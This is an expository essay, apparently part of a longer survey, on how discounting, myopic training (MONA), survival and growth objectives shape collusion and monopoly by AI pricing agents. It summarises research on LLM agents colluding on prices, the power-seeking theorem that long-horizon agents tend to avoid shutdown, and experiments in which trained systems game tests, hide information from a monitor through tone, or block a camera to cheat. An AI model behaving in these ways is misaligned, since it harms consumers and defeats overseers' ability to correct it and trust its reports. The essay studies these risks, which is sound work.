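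Automatically improving prompts can make such habits steadier. In Tian (2026), *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, two sellers shared a set of strategic instructions, which a language model rewrote after studying the results from several markets. After three rounds of rewriting, prices were more stable and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level, though total profit did not change significantly. The rewritten instructions advised the sellers to keep stable relative discounts and avoid identical prices, and they also worked in new markets. Nobody had asked for collusion, but one optimiser wrote the instructions for both sellers and saw both sets of records, so its position was similar to a single owner's. Firms that each improve their own prompts might get different results.

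### Differing horizons and more sellers

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage variety among pricing systems, and that merger reviews consider whether a deal would give rival systems the same objectives. The fall from +22% to +10% with one myopic seller supports this idea. However, a firm has little reason to be the myopic one. The demand formula and the reported prices imply the following profits per round, using a typical run for the mixed pair:

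| Seller | Profit against a patient rival | Profit against a myopic rival |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| Myopic | 0.298 | 0.223 |

A firm earns more with a patient agent in both cases, so if every firm chooses its own prompt, differences in their agents' horizons are likely to disappear unless the firms have other reasons for them, such as a start-up's need for quick revenue.

Using different models is not a dependable substitute. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets had an average profit index of 0.31, against 0.40 for markets with a single model, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index of all, at 0.92. The index was only 0.02 when all four models competed, which is more promising but only borderline significant after correction for the number of combinations. In mixed markets, the sellers that raised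 prices were also not the ones that gained most. Gemini charged about six cents more than DeepSeek when the two shared a market, but DeepSeek earned more. A regulator that looked only for the most profitable seller could miss the one keeping prices up.

More sellers raise the threshold and make it harder to settle on a price. The results of Keppo and colleagues support this from the fourth seller on, and prices in Garra's market fell sharply when a third seller ignored the others' prices. But in Lee's all-Claude markets, four sellers still captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion. Adding sellers helps less if they all use a model that tends to keep prices high.

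### The price of short-sightedness

A myopic objective removes the incentive to collude or to sell at a loss until a rival closes. It doesn't stop a seller that already has no competitors from charging the monopoly price, because that price gives the highest profit in the current period too. It can also badly harm other parts of a business.

For two sellers of identical goods that reprice monthly, the monthly discount factor must be below 0.5 to rule out collusion. At 0.5, a profit one year away is worth 1/4,096 as much as the same profit today. Suppose a machine costs 100 and saves 20 a month forever, starting next month. It pays for itself in five months, but at this discount factor the savings are worth only 20, so the seller does not buy it. The same seller would use up almost any renewable resource, as an impatient owner does in the simplest version of Clark's model.

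Honest dealing depends on patience in the same way as collusion. Suppose a seller earns 10 a month from a regular customer and could earn 15 once by supplying faulty goods, after which the customer leaves. The threshold formula gives (15 − 10)/15, so the seller stays honest if its discount factor is at least 1/3. A factor of 0.4 would keep it honest and still prevent two sellers of identical goods from colluding. If cheating brought in 30, honesty would require a factor of at least 2/3, which is high enough for the two sellers to collude, so no single discount factor could prevent both kinds of harm.

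A firm could give its pricing program a short horizon and leave investment, product quality and the care of resources to people or systems with a longer one. This limits the damage, but the two kinds of decision aren't fully separate. A short-horizon pricing program may charge regular customers so much that they leave next month. If the firm corrects this by rewarding the program for customers who return, the program's objective again depends on later periods, including how rivals will respond.

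## Long horizons and the incentive to take control

A cartel of patient sellers still faces courts, new competitors and customers who can buy less, but a much more capable optimiser might be able to stop all of them from correcting it. Researchers disagree about whether patience would make such a system more dangerous. Work on reinforcement learning suggests that, under most long-run objectives, a system does better by staying in operation and keeping its options open, which can mean preventing people from switching it off. An older argument from the economics of dictatorship suggests that patient rulers take less from their subjects because they will live off what those subjects produce later.

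### A measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most goals, while a prisoner in a cell has little power because most goals are out of reach. To measure the power of a position, they draw many reward functions at random and calculate how well an agent starting there could do on average if it pursued each one perfectly. The formula is

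POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get from s onwards. The average is over the randomly drawn reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining sum into a weighted average reward per period.

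Suppose an agent can either let its operators shut it down permanently or keep running. If it keeps running, it spends one period in a waiting state and then settles permanently in one of three other states, such as running a factory, a laboratory or a farm. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. This includes the off state, because an objective can score a world in which the agent is off as highly as any other. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The waiting state has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, because the agent can choose the best of the three states that follow.

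### Why most reward functions favour staying on

For an agent that cares only about the long run, the choice depends on the four end states. Any four different rewards, say 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so it is best in a quarter of the assignments, whatever the four numbers are. If the agent could reach 99 other end states, shutdown would be best in one assignment in a hundred.

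This result comes from symmetry and does not require the agent to fear death or enjoy control. For every reward function that makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the factory produces one that makes the factory best. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with chance events. When one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the game stops on a final screen that never changes if a ghost catches the player, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping the ghost, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

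The theorem about long-run outcomes applies to agents that maximise average reward, the same objective that protected the fish stock. Discounting weakens the effect. In the example, let x be the reward for the off state, y the reward for the waiting state and M the best of the other three. As a weighted average per period, shutdown is worth x and continuing is worth (1 − γ)y + γM. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, continuing is worth 1/2 + γ/4 on average, and the probability that shutdown is best is

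1/2 − γ/4

This is 50% for a fully myopic agent, 27.5% at a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, and close to 25% as γ approaches 1. A short horizon therefore only removes the advantage that staying on gets from later choices, without making shutdown attractive.

The horizon matters more if those choices take longer to reach. If the agent had to spend 100 periods in the waiting state, with the same reward each time, the probability would be 1/2 − γ¹⁰⁰/4, which is almost exactly 50% at a discount factor of 0.9, about 41% at 0.99 and about 27% at 0.999. Shortening the horizon therefore protects better against slow ways of gaining control than against quick ones.

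### What the theorem leaves open

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and experiments by Shah and colleagues showed that they may pursue something other than their reward. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases but have not proved this.

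The theorem's claim about "most" reward functions counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. A designer could in principle give shutdown the highest reward whenever an operator asks for it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but point out that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

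Gaining power does not always help an agent earn more reward. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which, for most reward functions, an agent does better by not seeking power. This can happen because POWER is an average, which a few very high rewards can raise, while the claim about "most" reward functions depends only on how many reward functions favour each choice.

The theorem also does not show that the agent would gain power at anyone else's expense. A robot can keep its options open simply by not breaking a vase. Turner and colleagues conjecture that with a discount factor near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they have no formal account of when this happens. POWER measures only the agent's own options, so an objective that counts people's options needs a separate measure.

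The theorem therefore gives designers reason to expect that a long-horizon objective will favour avoiding shutdown unless something in the reward counteracts this, though it doesn't establish how likely a real system is to try to avoid being shut down.

### The ruler who expects to stay

A system that took control might not take everything people have. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes all he can find, because another bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who expects to rule the same people for years, takes only part of what they produce, because they produce less when they expect to lose more of it. For example, if people produce 100 × (1 − t) when the ruler takes a share t, the ruler's revenue is 100·t·(1 − t), which peaks at 25 when t is one half.

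*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this argument to an AI system far more capable than people. The system gives no weight to human welfare, but people own something it needs, such as zinc for making paperclips. In the case closest to Olson's, no government can punish the system and people have nowhere to flee. In each period, it can take everything or levy a tax that leaves people enough to keep producing.

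Let S be the gain from taking everything once, T the tax revenue per period, and s what the system can take in each later period once people have lost their reason to produce. Taxing is better if

γ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

This is the same threshold as for collusion, with a seizure in place of a price cut. In the tax example, people who expect to lose half of their output produce 50. The ruler can take 25 in every period, or take all 50 now and get nothing afterwards if people stop producing. The threshold is 25/50, or 0.5. If people still produced 10 per period for the ruler to take after the seizure, the threshold would be 25/40, or 0.625.

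Thompson expects a superintelligent system to pass this test, because it has no natural lifespan and can be restored from a backup, so most of its existence lies in the future. But a long life doesn't guarantee a long horizon, because the discount factor is part of the objective. A program that could run for a thousand years may still maximise this year's profit.

Patience also gives people only limited protection. At the most profitable tax rate, people produce half of what they would produce untaxed and keep half of that, so they are left with a quarter of their untaxed output. Raising the discount factor further does not lower the tax. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output enough. By the same logic, the owner would have no reason to support anyone whose care cost more than they produced.

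Nobody can replace this ruler, however moderate the tax, so this is still a monopolising outcome. The two arguments are compatible because the theorem of Turner and colleagues bears on whether a patient optimiser would give up control, while Olson's argument concerns how it would use that control.

People do better in Thompson's model if they can leave. When several equally powerful AI systems each rule a territory, people can move part of their production to a rival, so each system has a reason to take less unless the systems collude. The same threshold applies, but s now stands for what a system can take after people have moved.

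Thompson also considers a system that has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing, so the system has to pay in advance if it wants more. It will pay if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of the goods, I is what it could gain by ignoring people, and β is its discount factor for the wait. If E is 10 and I is 6, β must be at least 0.6. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient system that people can neither punish nor escape.

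### Whether human output stays valuable

All of this assumes that the system gains more from people's future output than it could gain without them. Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage, under which someone who is better at every task can still benefit from leaving some tasks to others. An AI system that can produce zinc faster than people might still do better by leaving zinc to them and working on engineering problems that only it can solve.

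This shows that human labour could be worth something to the system. But people also need land, water and energy, which may be worth more in another use than their labour is. Suppose the land that supports a population yields 25 per period in taxes but would yield 30 if machines worked it. Then s is 30, which is more than T, and the threshold becomes 25/20, or 1.25. No discount factor is that high, so the system would seize the land however patient it was.

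If the machines are expensive, a more patient system has more reason to replace people with them. Suppose the machines cost 1,000 to build and yield an extra 5 per period, starting in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.99, that gain is worth 495 to the system, so it keeps taxing people. With a discount factor of 0.999, the gain is worth 4,995, so the system replaces people. The owner of a fishery in Clark's model makes the same comparison with other investments.

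Thompson briefly discusses a system that needs nothing from people. Such a system would have little reason to steal, and if it harmed people, for instance by polluting, they might pay it to stop. But a self-sufficient system might not value anything people had to offer, and they would also need a way to enforce the bargain. Thompson offers no evidence about how long human output would remain valuable, which depends on the cost of machines that don't yet exist. Olson's argument is therefore a weak reason to give a powerful system a long horizon.

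### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

Carlsmith discusses short horizons as one safeguard, but a seller too impatient to collude would also refuse to buy a machine that pays for itself in five months.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the short horizon without losing all foresight. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Instead of counting expected later rewards, MONA favours the action with the highest value of

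rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person, a group or a model of human judgement, but must judge the action without seeing its actual results. Training works as follows:

1. The system acts through a whole episode while the training program records each state, action and reward.
2. The program splits the record into single steps.
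3. It adds the overseer's approval to the reward for each step.
4. It updates the system with a standard learning algorithm, as if each step were a complete episode.

A reward at one step therefore never reinforces earlier actions. In the machine example, the purchase has an immediate reward of −100. A system trained with MONA learns to buy the machine if the overseer values the later savings at more than 100.

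The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through an undesired plan that works only when its steps are combined. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to make a profit using a computer and discovers that it can do so by sending ransomware. If its developers penalise it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code brings no benefit unless the overseer sees value in it.

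Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, at each step, a system that maximises the MONA objective has an incentive to influence only its current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a system also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, which could include whether anyone can switch it off. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer, and it doesn't guarantee that the trained system has no long-term goals, since these could come from earlier training or arise by accident.

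### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in the first two. In one setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system had learned to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. The system trained with MONA got a lower reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

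In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The ordinary system exceeded this limit, and MONA roughly reached it.

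A monitor checked the summaries for references to nationality and found almost none with either method. But the ordinary system had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions also changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. A regulator that reads the messages between pricing programs could miss hidden information in the same way.

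The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to do this, while fully myopic agents with accurate approval pushed in a single box. When the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well. The more boxes it took to block the camera, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned to block it.

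MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera, in about as many steps as it took to train a new one. This is encouraging, because Brown and Young found that features of an old target can still attract an agent after retraining. But Camera Dropbox has only one way to cheat, and the approval in this test was perfect.

### The cost of approval

MONA usually earns less reward than ordinary training because it does not optimise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought the move was a mistake would not have approved it. MONA finds the best policy if approval is perfect, and it does at least as well as a human expert if approval is based on how well that expert would do from each position. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought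 MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

The overseer can improve performance by letting approval depend more on results, but this brings back the incentive to cheat. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and approval depended on whether that decision earned a reward. The system being trained learned to influence the copy's decisions by hinting at nationality. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

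MONA can't prevent a harmful action that pays off within one step, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. If a step covers a whole negotiation, for example, a system could propose and conclude a price agreement within it.

A practical overseer would also have to need fewer resources than the perfect one in the grid. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with two simple models trained on recorded moves. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability of cheating, and the difference served as the approval. The table compares the best result with those for ordinary training and perfect approval, which Heath took from the original study's published data.

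| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. An agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe after full training.

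### Myopic training in a market

Farquhar and colleagues also tried to test whether MONA prevents collusion between two bidders in a series of auctions. The winner of each auction received a reward equal to the difference between its limit price for that auction and the price it paid. Each bidder had the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training over the whole series to teach the bidders to take turns winning for a penny. They expected MONA, which trains on one auction at a time, to lead each bidder to raise its bid up to its limit.

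The bidders trained with MONA behaved as expected, but those with ordinary training ended up bidding in the same way. The ordinarily trained bidders did try collusion. In one case, they used an opening bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. But they never settled on such a scheme, probably because of problems with the training set-up. The experiment therefore can't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

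Even if MONA works as intended, the outcome in a market depends on what the overseer approves. In the earlier market for identical goods, a fully myopic pricing program would undercut its rival to gain almost 800. But if a manager foresees a price war and reduces the approval reward for undercutting by more than 800, the program learns to keep the monopoly price. MONA discourages plans that the overseer doesn't understand, so it wouldn't discourage a cartel, which is easy to understand. An overseer who wanted competitive prices could use the approval reward to encourage price cuts, but the firm would choose the overseer, just as it writes the prompt.

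## Survival as the objective

A discounted sum of rewards counts the end of a firm, a supplier or a species only as the loss of later rewards, so a large enough early gain can outweigh it. A survival objective instead measures how likely a named party is to keep existing, or how long it lasts. Its effect on monopoly depends on which party the designer names.

### Whose survival counts

Suppose a program manages a firm's cash reserve of 100. Giving 30 to a struggling small supplier would cut the supplier's chance of closing this year from 40% to 5%, but raise the firm's own chance of failing from 2% to 5%. A program that maximizes the firm's chance of survival keeps the money. A program that maximizes the supplier's chance of survival, or the chance that both survive, gives the supplier the 30. If the two risks are independent, the payment raises the chance that both survive from about 59%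 to about 90%.

For a program that scores its own survival, the two figures matter only if they affect whether the firm will go on running it. It may therefore score higher by storing the firm's records in a form that no replacement could read. For a program that scores the survival of humanity, the payment makes almost no difference, so the objective gives no guidance in everyday business. In extreme cases its guidance is too strong, because any reduction in the risk of extinction, however small, outweighs everything else. A stable world in which one authority controls everybody could score very well.

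A party can also survive without being independent. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a captive wholesale customer, and the competitor would have stayed in business.

### Dividends and certain ruin

The mathematics of survival comes largely from insurance. In the model that Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903, an insurer collects premiums steadily, pays claims at random times, and fails when its reserve runs out. Albrecher and Thonhauser's *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance* explains that actuaries then concentrated on the probability of ruin. But if an insurer in the model avoids ruin forever, its reserve grows without limit, which is unrealistic. In 1957 Bruno de Finetti therefore proposed maximizing the expected discounted sum of the dividends paid to the owners before ruin.

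In de Finetti's model, the company gains or loses 1 in each period. *Optimal Dividends in the Dual Model with Diffusion* recounts that the best policy is a barrier. The company pays no dividends while its reserve is below a certain level, and pays out everything above that level.

Suppose the company gains with probability 0.6 and closes when its reserve reaches zero. If it never pays dividends, let h be the chance that its reserve ever falls one unit below the current level. Either it loses straight away, or it gains and then has to fall two units, so

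h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The relevant solution is h = 2/3. To fail from a reserve of x, the company must fall one unit x times, which has probability (2/3)ˣ. That is about 30% for a reserve of 3 and less than 3% for a reserve of 9.

With a barrier, the company is certain to fail eventually. If the reserve never exceeds 9, nine losses in a row are enough to close the company, and such a run is certain to occur in an endless series of periods. The owners accept this because they keep another unit in reserve only if it adds more than 1 to the value of future dividends. The table shows the best barrier for three discount factors and the company's average lifetime when it starts at that barrier.

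| Discount factor | Best barrier | Average time to ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 21 periods |
| 0.99 | 9 | about 520 periods |
| 0.999 | 21 | about 75,000 periods |

Patience postpones ruin a great deal, but no discount factor below 1 prevents it.

Hernández and Junca (2014), in *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint*, look for a compromise, since a company that minimises its risk of ruin pays no dividends at all. They maximise dividends on the condition that the company's expected lifetime, with later periods discounted, reaches a set minimum. For claims that follow an exponential distribution, they prove that the company can meet this condition by maximising the expected value of

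discounted dividends + Λ × discounted time in business

where Λ (lambda) is a number that depends on the required lifetime. The condition therefore works like a wage for staying in business. In their numerical example, claims of average size 1 arrive about once per period, premiums bring in 1.3 per period, and the discount rate is 0.1. Without the condition, the best barrier is only 0.8. If the company must do as well as one that is sure to last 20 periods, no policy is good enough when it starts with less than about 4.2. Where the condition can be met, the solution is still a barrier, so the company fails later but just as certainly.

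*Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* (2022) minimises an insurer's probability of ruin over a fixed period, subject to a target for the final surplus that requires the insurer to pay some dividends.

A company that scores only its own survival never has enough reserve, because in the example each further unit cuts its risk of ruin by a third. It also has a reason to attack its rivals. Suppose driving out a competitor would raise its chance of a gain from 0.6 to 0.7. With a reserve of 5, its risk of ruin is about 13%. If it spends 2 units to force the competitor out, the risk falls to (3/7)³, or about 8%. The company would therefore attack even if its owners never got the money back.

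### Profit maximisers and the firms that last

Economists have long defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by arguing that firms that don't go bankrupt. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, use de Finetti's objective to argue the reverse. Their firm has random earnings, decides how much to withdraw for its investors, and fails when its capital runs out. Its profit is the expected discounted sum of these withdrawals. To maximise profit, the firm sets a barrier and withdraws any capital above it, so it is certain to fail, and its expected lifetime is finite.

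A firm that pays out less can last forever. If its earnings have a mean of m and a variance of s per year, and it withdraws a constant w per year from an initial capital of y, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

as long as w is less than m. Take a firm with a capital of 50 and average earnings of 10, with a variance of 100. If it pays out 8 a year, it has an 86% chance of lasting forever. At 5 a year the chance is over 99%, and at 10 it is zero.

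Dutta and Radner also let the firm choose among projects with different risks. A profit maximiser close to bankruptcy picks the project with the highest ratio of mean to variance, which is the same project a firm concerned only with survival would pick. It takes larger risks as its capital approaches the barrier, and at the barrier it picks the project with the highest mean, regardless of variance.

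A firm that holds back profits can still attract investors if it could earn more than the market return, because it can pay them that return and keep the rest as a cushion. Such firms will exist if either firms differ in how much they could earn or investors could recover all of the start-up capital. When new firms arrive every year, the number that will never fail keeps growing while the number of profit maximisers levels off, so after a long time almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers.

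The argument has limits, some of which Dutta and Radner discuss. It fails if competitors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only profit maximisers. It also leaves out competition for customers, where their preliminary work suggested that profit maximisers could either survive or fail. And a finite lifetime can be very long, such as the 75,000 periods in the table, which gives a profit maximiser plenty of time to drive out its rivals before it fails. Its failure may then leave customers with no seller.

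### Growth and Kelly's rule

A firm that has lost most of its capital may survive but need years to recover. Growth objectives reflect this by scoring the rate at which wealth multiplies. Consider a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so an optimiser that maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round. Over many rounds, however, about half are wins and half are losses. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95).

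Suppose the bettor stakes only a fraction f of its wealth each time. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5f and a loss by 1 − 0.4f. Since wealth is a product of such factors, its logarithm is a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average of that sum per round settles at

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

The growth rate is highest where the slope of g is zero:

0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 1/4

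A quarter stake multiplies wealth by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss, so wealth grows by √1.0125 − 1, or about 0.6%, per round. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the general rule in 1956. The table shows the results of three stakes after 100 rounds, starting with a wealth of 1.

| Stake | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |
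| Half | 11.8 | 1.0 | 46% |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% |

A few extremely lucky sequences account for most of the expected wealth in the top row.

Kelly's rule never loses everything, but it does not maximise the chance of survival. Suppose a firm has to close if its wealth falls to half its initial amount. With Kelly's quarter stake, the expected value of 1/wealth stays constant, because the average of 1/1.125 and 1/0.9 is 1. The value of 1/wealth starts at 1, is at least 2 when wealth has halved, and falls towards 0 if wealth never halves. The chance of closing is therefore between 45% and 50%. Staking an eighth reduces this chance to roughly 12% and keeps about three quarters of the growth, but a firm concerned only with survival would not bet at all.

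### The argument from time averages

The physicist Ole Peters argued in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) that growth is the right objective for anyone who faces such bets repeatedly. The expected factor of 1.05 is an average over many imaginary copies of the bettor, each playing one round. A real bettor plays the rounds one after another and can't draw on the winnings of luckier copies. In an ergodic process, the average over copies equals the average over time. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic, so Peters recommends maximising its long-run growth rate, which leads to Kelly's rule. If each round instead added or subtracted a fixed sum, the same reasoning would lead back to maximising expected wealth. Peters concludes that economists can explain much of people's caution without assuming a psychological dislike of risk.

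Doctor, Wakker and Wang replied on behalf of economists in 2020 that standard theory assumes people maximise expected utility, not expected money, and doesn't need ergodicity. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility of 1738 already recommends a quarter stake in this bet. Paul Samuelson had objected in the 1970s that Kelly's rule isn't best for everyone, even though it almost certainly overtakes any other fixed stake eventually. Somebody who values each unit of wealth equally has good reason to stake everything each round, because their expected wealth after 100 rounds is 131.5, compared with 3.5 under Kelly's rule, despite an 86% chance of losing money.

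Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a rational agent should want growth, and the reply seems right that the arithmetic can't settle this. In practice, a designer needs to know whether the optimiser can share its losses with anyone. Several bettors who combine their money can play the role of Peters's imaginary copies. If three bettors each stake everything on a separate bet and divide the total equally after each round, their money grows by about 1.6% a round, more than twice the rate under Kelly's rule. A growth objective therefore rewards pooling risk. Independent firms can do this by insuring one another, but they can also do it by merging.

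### When the best grower owns the market

The main difficulty with growth objectives appears when several investors trade with one another. *Evolution and Market Behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) studies which investment rules accumulate wealth in the long run. In a simple version of its model, asset A pays out with probability 0.6 in each period, and asset B pays out otherwise. Investors split the payout in proportion to what they put into the asset that pays. Ann puts 60% of her investment into A and 40% into B, while Ben divides his equally.

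When A pays, Ann's wealth relative to Ben's rises by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2. When B pays, it falls by a factor of 40/50, or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

or about 2% per period. If they start with equal wealth, Ann typically owns 88% of the total after 100 periods and 99.8% after 300. Her rule, which matches the true probabilities, is Kelly's rule for this market, and no other division grows faster. She gets nearly all the wealth without a cartel, a lie or a price war.

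This result holds only if the investors live on their investments alone, for an unlimited time, and reinvest the same share of their wealth. If Ben reinvests 97% each period and Ann only 95%, the difference adds ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.021, to his log growth rate relative to hers, and he ends up with nearly everything despite his worse forecasts. In this early model, an investor who knows the true probabilities but is too cautious or too bold can also lose out to a worse forecaster whose portfolio happens to be closer to Kelly's.

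Wealth also concentrates on a rule, which several investors can share. If ten investors all use Ann's rule and save equally, their shares relative to one another never change. One of them gains on the others only if it forecasts better or saves more. In the model, a newcomer with a better rule can overtake even a very rich incumbent. An investor with Ann's rule who started with 1% of the wealth would typically own 99% after about 460 periods. This concentration leads to monopoly only if the richest investor can use its wealth to keep such newcomers out, for example by buying what they need.

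Later work removed the special role of Kelly's rule. Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), let investors decide how much to save as well as what to buy. Among equally patient investors, those with accurate forecasts then survive whatever their attitude to risk, because they can make up for an unsuitable portfolio by saving more. Blume and Easley extended this in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They assume that investors can trade claims on every possible event, which economists call a complete market, and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. Survival then depends on

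ln β − D

where β (beta) is the investor's discount factor and D measures how far the investor's probabilities are from the true ones. In the example, D is 0 for Ann and about 0.020 for Ben. Anyone whose index stays below the highest one eventually consumes almost nothing.

This follows from how investors trade. Each investor values a unit of consumption by its marginal utility (the benefit of one more unit), weighted by the discount factor and by the probability they gave to the events leading up to it. In a complete market, investors trade until the ratio of any two investors' weighted values is the same for every event and date. If Ben's weight falls towards zero relative to Ann's, his marginal utility must rise without limit relative to hers. With limited resources, this can happen only if his consumption shrinks towards zero.

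With equal discount factors, Ann therefore survives and Ben does not. If Ben's discount factor is 0.97 and Ann's is 0.95, Ben survives instead, even though his forecasts are wrong. Blume and Easley also show that the result can fail in incomplete markets, where an investor with mistaken beliefs may survive and a better forecaster may vanish. One reason is that excessive optimism can lead an investor to save more.

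Removing Kelly's rule from an AI investor's objective would thus not prevent it from accumulating nearly all the wealth. Under the conditions of the 2006 model, greater patience or better forecasts are enough for it to do so. A change outside the objective could help more. If Ben had a steady wage and could not sell or borrow against his future wages, he could always consume at least that much.

### Violations that shorten the future

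In reinforcement learning, designers can combine survival with another goal. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do so for systems that should stay within certain limits at every step. The program measures how far each action exceeds the limits, adds up these violations into a total c, and calculates

α = exp(−λc)

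where λ sets how severe the effect is. It then multiplies the current reward by α and uses γα instead of γ as the discount factor for everything that follows. An action within all limits has an α of 1 and changes nothing. With a γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.2, a single violation of size 1 reduces the value of that step and of the whole future by 18%. If the violation continues at every step, the discount factor is in effect 0.81, and the agent looks about five steps ahead instead of a hundred.

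Milosevic and colleagues interpret α as the probability that an imaginary process continues after each step. Survival means that this process has not yet ended, whatever happens to the physical system. They prove that adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as adding a term for the probability of survival. The constant plays the same role as the wage for staying in business in Hernández and Junca's dividend problem.

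The main experiments used simulated human bodies that learned to walk. The reward was 1 minus muscular effort, and the limits covered speed, footstep force and joint strain, among other things. For a body with 22 muscles, Milosevic and colleagues compared this objective with one based on survival alone. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Measure | Effort and survival | Survival only |
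|---|---|---|
| Survival probability | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Violation per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |

Scoring only survival did not increase survival. The small difference was within the variation between runs, while the body used more effort and exceeded its limits by more. The constant 1 in the ordinary reward already provided an incentive to survive, which probably explains why removing the effort term did not improve survival. Milosevic and colleagues treat this as a check on one simulated body and do not claim that either policy achieved the highest possible survival.

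A firm could use the same method to protect its trading partners by counting a violation whenever a supplier's orders fall below its viability threshold. Suppose a program earns 10 per period with a discount factor of 0.99, so its future is worth 1,000. If losing a supplier counts as a violation of size 1 in every later period, the loss reduces that value to about 43. The program would still give up the supplier for an immediate gain of more than about 1,170, because the method discourages violations without forbidding them. Milosevic and colleagues recommend other methods for systems that need a firm guarantee.

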